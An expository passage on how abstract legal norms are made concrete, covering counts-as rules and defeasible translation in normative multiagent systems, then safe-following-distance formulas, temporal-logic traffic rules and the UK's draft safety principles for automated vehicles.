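A drafter could avoid translation rules by writing every norm in concrete terms. In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre compare laws with and without such rules for a society in which anyone who fences a field becomes its owner. One version of the law forbids entering a fenced field. The other forbids trespassing on property and includes a constitutive norm that a fenced field counts as property. The same violations occur in the same situations under both versions.

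A legal concept such as property becomes useful as the law grows. Suppose there are five ways to acquire property and ten norms about it, on trespass, tax, inheritance and so on. Without the concept, the drafter has to cover 50 combinations. The concept reduces these to five counts-as rules and ten norms, and a sixth way of acquiring property then takes one new rule instead of ten amendments. If there is only one norm and one way to acquire property, the concept just adds a rule. Boella and van der Torre accept that designers have to trade abstraction against the complexity of the whole system.

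An exception can go in the norm itself or in the rule that defines what the norm covers. To let people cross a fenced field to reach a river, lawmakers could permit them to enter that property or decide that a fenced field beside a river doesn't count as property. Boella and van der Torre point out that these are different rules. For instance, if the field isn't property, a tax on property no longer applies to it either.

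Researchers have used the same device with agents that learn by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), turning right counts as proceeding, so a norm about proceeding also covers right turns. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example that taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing.

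### Levels of abstractness

Grossi and Dignum arrange facts on levels of abstraction. For example, "the donor signed form 32" is a fact on a concrete level, and "the donor consented" is a fact on a more abstract level. The formula $\Box_i A$ means that $A$ holds on level $i$, and $i<j$ means that level $i$ is less abstract than level $j$.

Each level is a context with its own truths. The logic assigns each level a set of possible situations, and $A$ holds on a level if $A$ is true in all of them. The set always contains at least one situation, so a contradiction can't hold on any level.

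Sometimes neither of two levels is more abstract than the other. For example, the Dutch police keep registers of severe crime and provisional registers. Both come under the general law on police registers, but different facts can count as personal data in each.

A translation rule leads from a concrete level to a more abstract one:

$$\Box_i A \Rightarrow \Box_j B \qquad \text{with } i<j$$

The arrow marks a default. If $A$ holds on level $i$, a program may conclude that $B$ holds on level $j$, unless this would cause a contradiction. A norm has almost the same form, $\Box_i A \Rightarrow \Box_j O(B)$, but its conclusion is that $B$ ought to hold. A program can therefore translate a fact with the first kind of rule and then apply a norm to the result.

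A fact that holds on one level holds on another only if a rule makes it hold there. Grossi and Dignum considered a general principle that whatever holds on an abstract level also holds on the more concrete levels below it. They left it out because it would have restricted the relations between levels more than they needed.

### Signing under threat

Translation rules have to be defeasible because a signature doesn't always show consent. Let $h$ be the level of the hospital's paperwork and $r$ the level of the transplant regulation. The two rules about form 32 are then:

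$$d_1:\quad \Box_h\,\mathrm{signed} \Rightarrow \Box_r\,\mathrm{consent}$$

$$d_2:\quad \Box_h(\mathrm{signed}\land\mathrm{threatened}) \Rightarrow \Box_r\,\neg\mathrm{consent}$$

If the donor signs freely, only $d_1$ applies, and there is consent. If somebody has threatened the donor, both rules apply and lead to opposite conclusions. Grossi and Dignum give priority to the more specific rule, so the program applies $d_2$ first and concludes that there is no consent. It then can't apply $d_1$, because that rule's conclusion would contradict what already holds on level $r$.

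The principle that the more specific rule takes priority also lets an ambulance pass a red light, and in both settings it fails when neither rule is more specific than the other. Suppose the donor signs form 32 under threat and, a week later, freely signs an electronic form that also counts as consent. Under $d_2$ there is still no consent, because the threatened signature remains a fact, but under the rule for the electronic form there is consent. Neither rule is more specific, so the conflict remains.

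The problem comes from the wording of $d_2$. A signature under threat doesn't count as consent, but $d_2$ makes it count as the absence of consent, which is a stronger claim. A rule that only switched off $d_1$ would not affect the electronic form. Grossi and Dignum's format has no such rule, although a drafter could rank the electronic form above $d_2$. They also mention that lawyers rank rules by authority and date, and warn that different rankings can conflict.

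### The police register

Grossi and Dignum's main worked example comes from the Dutch law on police registers. Under Article 13a, a register of severe crime may include personal data only if they concern suspects or certain other people. A model regulation lists the data that the register may contain: financial and corporate data, data about nationality and so on. Let $a$ be the abstract level of the law, $c$ the concrete level of the register and $d$ a piece of data. With $P$ for "permitted", part of Article 13a becomes

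$$\Box_a(\mathrm{personal}(d)\land\mathrm{suspect}(d)) \Rightarrow \Box_c\,P(\mathrm{include}(d))$$

and part of the list becomes the translation rule

$$\Box_c\,\mathrm{nationality}(d) \Rightarrow \Box_a\,\mathrm{personal}(d)$$

Now suppose that $d$ is a suspect's nationality. The derivation should show that the police may include it:

1. $\Box_c(\mathrm{nationality}(d)\land\mathrm{suspect}(d))$, by assumption.
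2. $\Box_c\,\mathrm{nationality}(d)$, from 1, because if two facts hold together on a level, each of them holds there.
3. $\Box_a\,\mathrm{personal}(d)$, from 2 by the translation rule.
4. $\Box_a(\mathrm{personal}(d)\land\mathrm{suspect}(d))$.
5. $\Box_c\,P(\mathrm{include}(d))$, from 4 by Article 13a.

Step 4 doesn't follow. Grossi and Dignum derive it from the translation rule and the general laws of $\Box$, but these only put "personal" on the abstract level. The fact that $d$ concerns a suspect is still on the concrete level. The closest formula the logic provides is $\Box_a\Box_c\,\mathrm{suspect}(d)$, which means that it holds on the abstract level that $d$ concerns a suspect on the concrete level. This only restates the concrete fact, and $\Box_a\,\mathrm{suspect}(d)$ doesn't follow from it.

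A small model proves that step 4 doesn't follow from steps 1 to 3. Level $c$ has a single situation, in which $d$ is about nationality and concerns a suspect. Level $a$ also has a single situation, in which $d$ is personal but doesn't concern a suspect. Steps 1 to 3 are true in this model and step 4 is false. Adding the principle of inheritance that Grossi and Dignum left out wouldn't help, because it passes facts down from abstract levels to concrete ones.

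"Suspect" therefore needs its own translation rule:

$$\Box_c\,\mathrm{suspect}(d) \Rightarrow \Box_a\,\mathrm{suspect}(d)$$

Step 1 also gives $\Box_c\,\mathrm{suspect}(d)$. The new rule turns this into $\Box_a\,\mathrm{suspect}(d)$, which together with step 3 yields step 4. Although the same word appears on both sides, whoever writes the rule has to decide whether an officer's entry marking someone as a suspect is enough, because the officer might have made it on a hunch when the law requires reasonable grounds.

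The missing rule also affects Grossi and Dignum's definition of an abstract norm. They call a norm abstract if a translation rule leads to its condition or its content, and concrete otherwise. The condition of Article 13a is that the data are personal and concern a suspect. Their example has a rule that leads to "personal" but none that leads to the combination, so Article 13a is concrete if the definition is read literally. They clearly mean it to be abstract, and it would be if the definition considered each part of a condition separately.

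The formula for Article 13a also leaves out the word "only", so it permits the police to include certain data in the register without forbidding them to include anything else. In standard deontic logic, something isn't forbidden just because no rule permits it. A program would therefore need another rule to exclude other data, such as the weather.

### Working back from an obligation

In the police example, the abstract term is in the norm's condition. The technical report *Abstract and Concrete Norms in Institutions* (Grossi and Dignum, 2004) gives another example of this. Only authorised hospitals may take organs from living donors, and a hospital counts as authorised if it meets the quality criteria in Article 11 of the Spanish regulation. If a program is told that a hospital meets these criteria, it can infer that the hospital may take organs from living donors.

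An agent that wants to comply often has the opposite problem, because the abstract term is in what the norm requires. Suppose a hospital must obtain the donor's consent, and signing form 32 counts as consent. The hospital has a duty to use form 32 only if nothing else counts. If an electronic form also counts, the hospital must get a signature on one or the other.

Grossi and Dignum write "only" as an operator on translation rules but don't define it, leaving this half of the problem open. "Only" is hard to define because it depends on the whole list of rules. When the hospital adds an electronic form, a conclusion that was correct the day before becomes false, though the norm and the rule for form 32 haven't changed. They compare this to a method in logic programming that treats a list of rules as complete, so a statement is true only if some rule on the list makes it true.

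A monitor doesn't need to solve this problem. It detects a signature, translates it into consent and checks the norm. An agent planning what to do has to start with "consent" and find all the acts that would achieve it, including any that nobody thought to list.

### Three readings of "counts as"

People use "counts as" for several relations. Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008), in *The many faces of counts-as*, separate three of them, from mere classification within a context to a rule that helps create the context. The Spanish rule on legal age can illustrate all three:

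| Reading | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classificatory | It is true in the context, and perhaps everywhere | A nineteen-year-old counts as being at least eighteen |
| Proper classificatory | It is true in the context but not everywhere | A nineteen-year-old counts as being of legal age |
| Constitutive | It is also one of the rules that define the context | Being at least eighteen counts as being of legal age |

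Spanish law contains the constitutive rule in the last row. The statement in the first row is arithmetic, so it is true in any country. Together they imply the statement in the middle row, which is true in Spain although no article of Spanish law mentions nineteen-year-olds.

On the classificatory reading, counts-as statements can be chained within a single context. If every $A$ in the context is a $B$, and every $B$ in it is a $C$, then every $A$ in it is a $C$. The inference can fail if the context changes from one statement to the next. A nineteen-year-old who moves to a country where people come of age at 21 is still at least eighteen, but this no longer makes them of legal age.

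Grossi and Dignum describe how rules from different contexts can be validly chained together. A hospital in Valencia has a rule that holding a suitable identity card counts as being eighteen. Under Spanish law, being eighteen counts as being of legal age. The hospital inherits the rules of Spanish law, so it can combine the two and count someone with a suitable card as being of legal age. A hospital abroad that copied Valencia's identity card rule wouldn't also acquire the Spanish age limit.

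On the constitutive reading, a chain of rules does not produce a new rule, even within one context. For example, existing rules imply that a Spanish identity card makes its holder an adult, but nobody has laid that down as a rule. When the links are defaults, each can also fail separately. Grossi and Dignum therefore accept only a weak kind of chain, in which the program checks each link in turn instead of replacing them all with one rule from the first fact to the last.

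The readings also differ on whether everything counts as itself. Under the classificatory reading, it trivially does. Boella and van der Torre reject this for constitutive norms, because these norms sort physical facts into legal categories, and a fence is not a legal category. The proper classificatory reading also excludes it, because "a fence counts as a fence" is true everywhere.

### A change of context during a crisis

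Some contexts are stable, such as the Spanish law that governs a hospital in Valencia, but others can change within minutes, as when one kind of emergency turns into another. Suppose the emergency services have a crisis-management system in which a commander sets the current context, and one of its norms requires workers to inform their superior adequately. After a car crash, a spoken "ok" is adequate. In a flood, the worker has to send a traceable message, because more people depend on the report and somebody may later need to establish who knew what.

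The norm has the same wording in both contexts, and only the translation rule differs. "Violation" and "fulfilment" are abstract terms too, so the system's designer can define them with counts-as rules. For example, if a worker should inform a superior by some deadline, informing them in time counts as fulfilment, and missing the deadline counts as a violation.

This resembles a proposal that the logician Alan Ross Anderson made in the 1950s. He reduced obligation to violation, so that "$A$ is obligatory" means that the absence of $A$ necessarily involves a violation, $V$:

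$$O(A) \;\equiv\; \Box(\neg A \rightarrow V)$$

Here the box has no index and means "necessarily". In a system based on counts-as, the connection holds only within a context. A separate $V$ for each norm also helps, since a single symbol would show that somebody had broken a norm but not which one.

Suppose a worker says "ok" over the radio and sends nothing else before the deadline. The same brute fact leads to different results:

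| | Car crash | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The worker says "ok" | The worker says "ok" |
| Does this count as informing adequately? | Yes | No |
| Status of the norm at the deadline | Fulfilled | Violated |

A program can compute this table using only rules that match conditions to conclusions, without a special logic for "ought". The reduction is less helpful to the worker, who wants to know what to do. An agent can work out from the rule for violations that it must adequately inform its superior by the deadline. But it has to work backwards through the translation rules, the problem that Grossi and Dignum left open, to find out that this means sending a traceable message.

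When the commander switches the context from crash to flood, the flood's counts-as rules replace those for the crash. This immediately changes the concrete meaning of every abstract term that the two contexts translate differently, and of every norm that uses those terms. For example, if the two contexts also had different rules about who counts as a worker's superior, a worker might have to give a report to someone else after the switch.

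A switch also raises the question of how to treat earlier acts. A worker may have said "ok" a minute before the commander declared a flood. If the program recalculates everything from the recorded facts, a duty the worker had already fulfilled becomes open again, or violated if its deadline has passed. If the program keeps the old result, nobody can trace the report. It would be fairer to leave the old duty fulfilled and create a new one to send a message, with its own deadline. Workers also have to be told about the switch, since anyone who still thinks the incident is a car crash will keep saying "ok" in good faith.

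### Translating norms before the program runs

A designer can also translate the norms in advance and leave the abstract terms out of the finished program. In *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum complain that formal accounts of norms focus on declaring what ought to be the case. They argue that people have to translate a norm into an operational form to implement it.

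If the designer translated the norm at design time, the software for a car crash would contain the instruction "say 'ok' to your superior" and no mention of adequacy. Such a program is simpler to run and test, but it can't adapt if the crash turns into a flood unless the designer has prepared a second version and a way of switching to it. The reason for the instruction would also be recorded only in the design documents, so if the service changed its idea of adequate information, somebody would have to find every instruction that depended on the old one. Translation at design time therefore works well for a stable institution with one context, such as an auction site, but poorly for emergencies.

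Translating a norm in advance can also produce a concrete rule that breaks a more abstract one. In *Governing Governance*, King (2016) developed a way to check for this, in which concrete norms can count as more abstract norms. For example, a national duty to store telephone records might count as a duty to interfere with people's privacy, which a charter of rights could forbid. King formalised the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, its Data Retention Directive and a set of data retention regulations. His program works out whether applying the lower rules in some situation would violate the higher ones. If so, it can search for a minimal set of changes to the counts-as rules that would restore compliance, to stay as close as possible to what the rules' designers intended.

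### Grounding an institution for robots

Manufacturers rarely build robots for a particular institution, so *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) describes the institution and the robots separately and then connects the two. An institution consists of roles, actions, artifacts and norms. In football, these include the role of goalkeeper, the action of defending, the goals, and the norm that a goalkeeper must defend their own goal. The description of the robots, called the domain, lists the available agents and objects, what the agents can do, and which objects they can do it with.

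A grounding connects an abstract norm to concrete facts by linking roles to agents, artifacts to objects, and actions to behaviours. When children play football in a meadow, for example, they can make Tom the goalkeeper, use two trees as goalposts, and count blocking the ball as defending. Robots can use the same institution with a different grounding. If they have no legs, pushing the ball can count as kicking it. Each agent has only one role, but one behaviour can count as several actions.

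Tomic and colleagues first check whether a grounding is admissible, which requires that every role has the right number of agents and that each agent can perform the actions its role obliges it to, with the required objects. They then check whether the agents' behaviour over time adheres to the norms. They express this as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a program looks for values of variables that satisfy a set of conditions. A planner can use the same check to choose behaviour that complies. They also demonstrate the framework with physical robots, so it is closer to real use than the logic of translation rules.

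The meaning of each norm depends on how the designer defines its verb. In one definition from Tomic and colleagues, an agent that "must" do something has to do it at least once, regardless of the object. So a goalkeeper who blocks one ball in midfield has complied with the norm to defend the goal. Tomic and colleagues also allow stricter definitions, and a designer can add norms about where an action takes place and which object the agent uses.

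A grounding is a set of pairs, without priorities or exceptions. A designer could pair signing a form with consenting, but the framework has nothing like $d_2$ to withdraw that pair when someone threatens the donor. This would be a serious gap in a hospital, but it matters little in football, where the players settle what counts as a goalpost before the game.

### Why a red hat can't count as consent

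The conditions for an admissible grounding don't test whether the grounding makes sense. For example, Tomic and colleagues' agents include a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean a brush. A designer could make this robot the goalkeeper, pair the goal with the brush, and pair defending with cleaning. The norm about defending the goal wouldn't rule out this grounding, because there would be one goalkeeper and it could perform its duty.

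Grossi and Dignum acknowledge the same limit in their own work. Their logic only works out what follows from the translation rules, so people have to supply sensible ones. Signing a form seems a reasonable way to consent to an organ donation and wearing a red hat does not, but the logic accepts a translation rule for either. It would also accept a rule that the daily temperature counts as a personal datum. Their technical report gives a worse example, a rule by which killing the donor counts as obtaining consent.

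They suggest restricting the rules with an ontology, a formal description of the concepts on each level and how they are related. This could exclude killing the donor, because consenting never implies the death of the person who consents. It is less clear that an ontology could exclude the red hat, because people can agree to give almost any gesture a meaning, as bidders do at an auction. A hospital could announce that donors consent by wearing red hats, but people also wear hats when they are cold, so someone might be taken to have consented to donating a kidney without intending to.

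A form is better because people seldom sign one unintentionally, and because it can state what they are agreeing to. These advantages matter because the consent requirement is meant to ensure that the donor has understood and decided. Whoever proposes a translation rule, whether a lawyer, a programmer or the people it will affect, can test it by asking how somebody could perform the concrete act without having decided anything. A donor could sign form 32 under threat, or without being able to read it, and neither $d_1$ nor $d_2$ makes an exception for a donor who can't read it.

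## What does "drive carefully" require of a self-driving car?

A self-driving car can measure gaps, speeds and braking rates, but no sensor can detect careful driving, so somebody has to decide which gaps, speeds and braking rates count as careful. Engineers at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, have done this with equations. Computer scientists have rewritten traffic rules in temporal logic, and the British government has drafted ten principles based on how careful drivers behave.

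### The safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could harm others. Its interpretation of this duty, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is designed so that a car can compute it and engineers can prove that the car follows it.

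They doubt that anyone could establish safety by counting miles instead. They put the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and assume that society would accept only one in a billion from machines. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours of testing is 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after a change to the planning software. Even a test of that length could mislead, because a car that has one accident every $N$ hours on average has at least a 13 per cent chance of completing $N$ hours without any.

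No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since a car with others on every side can't escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes one. It formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and don't take it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
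5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

"Recklessly" and "careful" are as abstract here as in "drive carefully", so the definitions have to do the translating. For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a bad case. The front car brakes hard, the rear car goes on accelerating until it reacts, and it then brakes more gently than the front car. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ the rear car's response time and $\alpha$ its highest acceleration during that time. Let $b$ be the lowest rate at which it then brakes, and $B$ the highest rate at which the front car brakes. The safe distance follows in four steps:

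1. The front car travels $v_f^2/2B$ before it stops.
2. The rear car travels $v_r\rho+\tfrac12\alpha\rho^2$ while it reacts, and reaches a speed of $v_r+\alpha\rho$.
3. It then needs another $(v_r+\alpha\rho)^2/2b$ to stop.
4. The gap at the start must cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12\alpha\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\alpha\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right\}$$

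It is enough to compare where the cars stop. Because $b$ is smaller than $B$, once the cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during it. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at up to 8 m/s², the safe distance is $20+1+60.5-25=56.5$ metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to about 40.3 and the safe distance to about 36.3 metres.

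### How much care the parameters demand

The formula turns "keep a safe distance" into a number, but only after somebody has chosen the parameters. Both cars are still doing 20 m/s in each of these cases:

| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| The first example above | 56.5 m |
| The rear car doesn't accelerate while reacting | 45.0 m |
| The rear car takes 1.6 seconds to react | 76.8 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m |
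| Snow halves both braking rates | 92.0 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and reacts in 0.2 seconds | 13.7 m |

Many drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 40 metres at this speed. One of the two worked examples gives a shorter distance and the other a longer one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. If the rear car assumes that the front car could stop instantly, it treats every car ahead as stationary, and traffic can't flow normally. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap, a lane carries about 1,740 cars an hour with a gap of 36.3 metres, 1,170 with 56.5 and 830 with 81.5. Assuming that the rear car will brake harder shortens the required gap, but the car must then actually brake that hard when the gap becomes unsafe, which is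 unpleasant for passengers.

The parameters determine what drivers may assume about one another, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) supports treating this as a social decision. It restates RSS in deontic logic as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, with the line between the two depending on what a particular society accepts.

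The parameters can also vary with the weather. If someone supplied braking rates for snow, a parent who doesn't know what careful driving in snow involves could get an answer from the formula. There would still be a choice between driving more slowly and keeping a longer gap, because slowing to 10 m/s reduces the required gap from 92 metres to 34.5.

The last row of the table is a problem for RSS as an account of careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a robotic car usually reacts faster than a human and can brake more effectively, so its parameters can be different. With a response time of 0.2 seconds, it could follow less than 14 metres behind another car at 72 km/h. It would not hit the car in front, but that car's driver would probably call it tailgating. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want their interpretation of the law to match how people understand it, and people may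 expect a careful driver to avoid both hitting and frightening others.

### From a distance to a duty

When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. The short gap alone doesn't put the rear car at fault, since another driver may have just cut in. During the response time, the rear car must not accelerate faster than $\alpha$. It must then brake at $b$ or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. If the cars collide, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible.

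They prove by induction that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $B$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a separate proof for cars travelling in the same direction, produced with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion. Neither proof justifies the parameters. In the first example, a front car that brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8 stops in 2.8 metres less, and a car following exactly 56.5 metres behind could hit it.

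Each proper response limits only how fast a car may accelerate, so a car surrounded by others can calculate the limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this method would fail if a car also had to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, because it might have to brake for the car ahead at the same time. The driver at a red light with an ambulance behind has a similar problem. RSS avoids such conflicts partly by not requiring cars to speed up for traffic behind them.

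The equations also depend on judgements about fault. When two cars approach each other in the same lane, both must brake, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require the one going the wrong way to brake harder. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and the car going the right way brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 6 m/s², the safe distance is about 143 metres. The laws of motion determine that distance from the braking rates, but not which car should brake harder.

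### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Many traffic rules depend on the order in which things happen, so researchers have written them in temporal logic. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, 2020) wrote that traffic rules are fuzzy and that nobody had produced a consistent machine-readable set for any driving domain. They proposed a method for analysing rules from a legal perspective and formalising them, and used linear temporal logic to write a set for dual carriageways.

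A simple example shows what this involves. Suppose that in a country where people drive on the left, a rule forbids overtaking on the left unless the traffic to the right is in a slow queue. For a given pair of cars, one could write

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\big(\mathrm{behind}\land((\mathrm{left}\land\neg\mathrm{queue})\;\mathbf{U}\;(\mathrm{left}\land\mathrm{ahead}))\big)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". The formula forbids a car to start behind another and then stay to its left, with no slow queue, until it is ahead. Before a program can check this, somebody has to settle several points:

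| Word | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|
| Slow | The speed below which traffic counts as slow |
| Queue | How many cars make a queue, and how close together they must be |
| Behind, ahead | Whether to compare bumpers or the middles of the cars |
| Overtaking | Whether a car overtakes if it keeps a steady speed while the other slows down |

The formula treats the steady car as overtaking, which settles the last point, perhaps unintentionally. It also permits the whole manoeuvre if there is a slow queue for even a single moment while the two cars are level. A drafter who prefers defeasible rules could write the ban and the permission for queues as separate rules and give priority to the more specific one, but would still have to define "slow".

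Esterle and colleagues evaluated their formulas on a public dataset. The compliance rates in such tests depend on the thresholds as well as on the drivers. Suppose three cars pass on the left of queues moving at 40, 55 and 70 km/h. If "slow" means below 50 km/h, one of the three complies, and if it means below 60 km/h, two do. A car 45 metres behind another at 20 m/s keeps a safe distance if its assumed braking rate is 6 m/s², but not if it is 4 m/s². When many recorded drivers break a formalised rule, researchers have to work out whether the drivers were careless or the formula was too strict, and they can't do this from the recording alone.

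Linear temporal logic puts events in order but doesn't time them. For a time limit, researchers can use metric temporal logic. For example, a driver may be allowed $t$ seconds to restore a safe gap after somebody cuts in:

$$\mathbf{G}(\mathrm{cutin}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,t]}\,\mathrm{safegap})$$

Here $\mathbf{F}_{[0,t]}$ means "at some moment within the next $t$ seconds", and $t$ is one more threshold to choose.

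The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites formalised rules for motorways and intersections, work on the exceptions to traffic rules, and a system that uses a language model to translate rules into metric temporal logic. A language model can save a drafter time, but someone still has to check the numbers it assigns to words like "slow".

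Rules that seem reasonable separately can also conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) separates the spatial and temporal aspects of each rule. It proposes turning the temporal part into a diagram of behaviour, then into a timed automaton, which is a state machine with clocks. Running the automata for several rules in parallel could show which rules conflict and whether a car can safely obey them all. A driver with only the printed rules might not find this out until several of them apply at once on the road.

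### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The minister must have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must report every year on how far the performance of authorised vehicles is consistent with it. The Act's aims for the principles are that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them.

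The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation document for the draft statement, describes how the government chose this standard. In 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed. When the previous government proposed the first option, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

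From June to September 2025, the Department asked for evidence on what the standard should mean. It received 80 responses, including 11 from safety and road-user groups, nine from insurers and seven from developers or manufacturers, according to its summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). Most respondents who described careful and competent driving listed behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, braking smoothly and obeying the law. A few replied that the standard can't be defined precisely, because it means different things to different people and the case law contains no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving.

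The Department also commissioned six workshops with members of the public, in three places. *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the workshops were deliberative, meaning that participants had time to learn about the subject and discuss it before forming a view. Participants moderately supported the phrase "careful and competent", and supported it more when they understood that it meant better than average, but they often found it ambiguous. Like the written respondents, they explained it in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. One suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark.

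### The ten draft principles

The Department published its draft on 17 June 2026. It sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. From the behaviours people had listed, officials identified five themes: vehicle control, hazard perception and response, obeying traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. They turned these and several other concerns into ten principles:

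| Principle | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Speed limits, signs, markings, roadworks, diversions | When it would be careful to break a rule |
| 2. Keep control of the vehicle | Smooth and stable driving, even in unexpected events | How smooth |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Action to avoid or minimise harm | What is "timely" and "contextually appropriate" |
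| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | A change of driving strategy | How wide "safe margins" are |
| 5. Behave predictably | Clear signals to other road users | What others will understand |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | No disproportionate increase in risk to any group | What is disproportionate |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users | Groups at risk, such as cyclists, children and disabled people | What being "considerate" involves |
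| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Responding to officials' instructions | Whether to cross a red light for an ambulance when nobody has given an instruction |
| 9. Operate only within design limits | A strategy for when the vehicle may exceed them | What the limits are |
| 10. Suit the territory | Comparison data from similar places and suitable British drivers | How similar the places must be |

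The sixth principle developed from a proposed principle of equality and fairness, which 85 per cent of those who answered the question supported. The ninth and tenth cover features specific to self-driving vehicles.

The tenth comes closest to defining a careful driver. When developers compare their vehicles with human drivers, their data should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and following the traffic rules. Developers therefore know whom to leave out of the comparison, but police or insurance records may not show whether a driver was distracted.

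The first principle is concrete because it borrows from existing law, but the vehicle still has to recognise when that law applies. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its motorways in November 2026, after incidents that included three cars driving into a construction zone on one day. Driving into the zone was clearly wrong, even without a more precise definition of "construction zone".

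Some regulators have described the careful driver by pointing to an actual standard of skill. According to the Department, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition for automated lane-keeping systems based on a driver good enough to enter driving-examiner training. Two British agencies have developed a list of behavioural competencies for self-driving vehicles from the framework that driving examiners use. Such tests replace an abstract phrase with the judgement of trained people, so they don't need a numerical limit for every situation, but examiners may disagree.

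### Arguments about more detail

Some respondents to the call for evidence wanted the standard to be measurable. They suggested requiring self-driving vehicles to be ten times safer than humans, or to react in less than 1.6 seconds, which they said courts consider a reasonable reaction time for a human driver. Others recommended a model based on speed, space, surprise and consequence, which includes measurable criteria for managing speed. Many respondents wanted the principles to help insurers by defining acceptable levels of risk. Even many supporters of the government's approach wanted clear guidance on how officials would assess compliance.

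Other respondents worried that manufacturers might have to produce the same evidence twice, in different forms, if British requirements went beyond an international regulation on automated driving systems that the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe was then preparing. Respondents also pointed out that results depend on where a vehicle drives, and that figures for human drivers often don't cover the same conditions.

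Respondents often discussed a higher standard together with a more detailed one, but the two are different, because a regulator could raise the standard or leave it where it is using either very detailed or very vague rules. Those who wanted a higher standard argued that machines don't get tired or distracted and that the public will forgive them less. Those against it expected higher costs and slower deployment, which would delay any safety benefits. One feared that other road users would find the vehicles excessively cautious.

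The Department rejected numerical targets, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It reasoned that no self-driving vehicles yet operate at scale in Britain, so trials there would be too small to give statistically significant results for some time. Accident rates also vary between types of road, some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, and collision figures arrive too late to inform authorisation decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar argument against relying on miles driven. The Department also cites American research by Waymo that found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, but takes this as evidence that the cars outperform an average driver, which is a lower standard than matching a careful and competent driver.

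These are good reasons not to set targets for collisions, but they don't rule out thresholds for behaviour. An inspector can measure a following distance or a reaction time on a test track without waiting for millions of miles of data. The draft could therefore have defined the "safe margins" in its fourth principle with a formula like the one in RSS, and left the parameters to guidance. But developers might then design cars to pass the test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same objection to approving cars by testing them on a list of scenarios, since a car may pass those and fail in slightly different ones.

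The Department also assumes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible, but a vehicle can brake smoothly and signal correctly in every test and still make mistakes that people don't. The annual reports should eventually show whether the assumption holds.

### Responses to the draft

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport-technology association ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation, as did techUK, a trade association for technology companies. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK welcomes the decision to use behaviours instead of numerical targets, but asks for further guidance to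 explain the short principles and wants officials to judge behaviour proportionately and in context.

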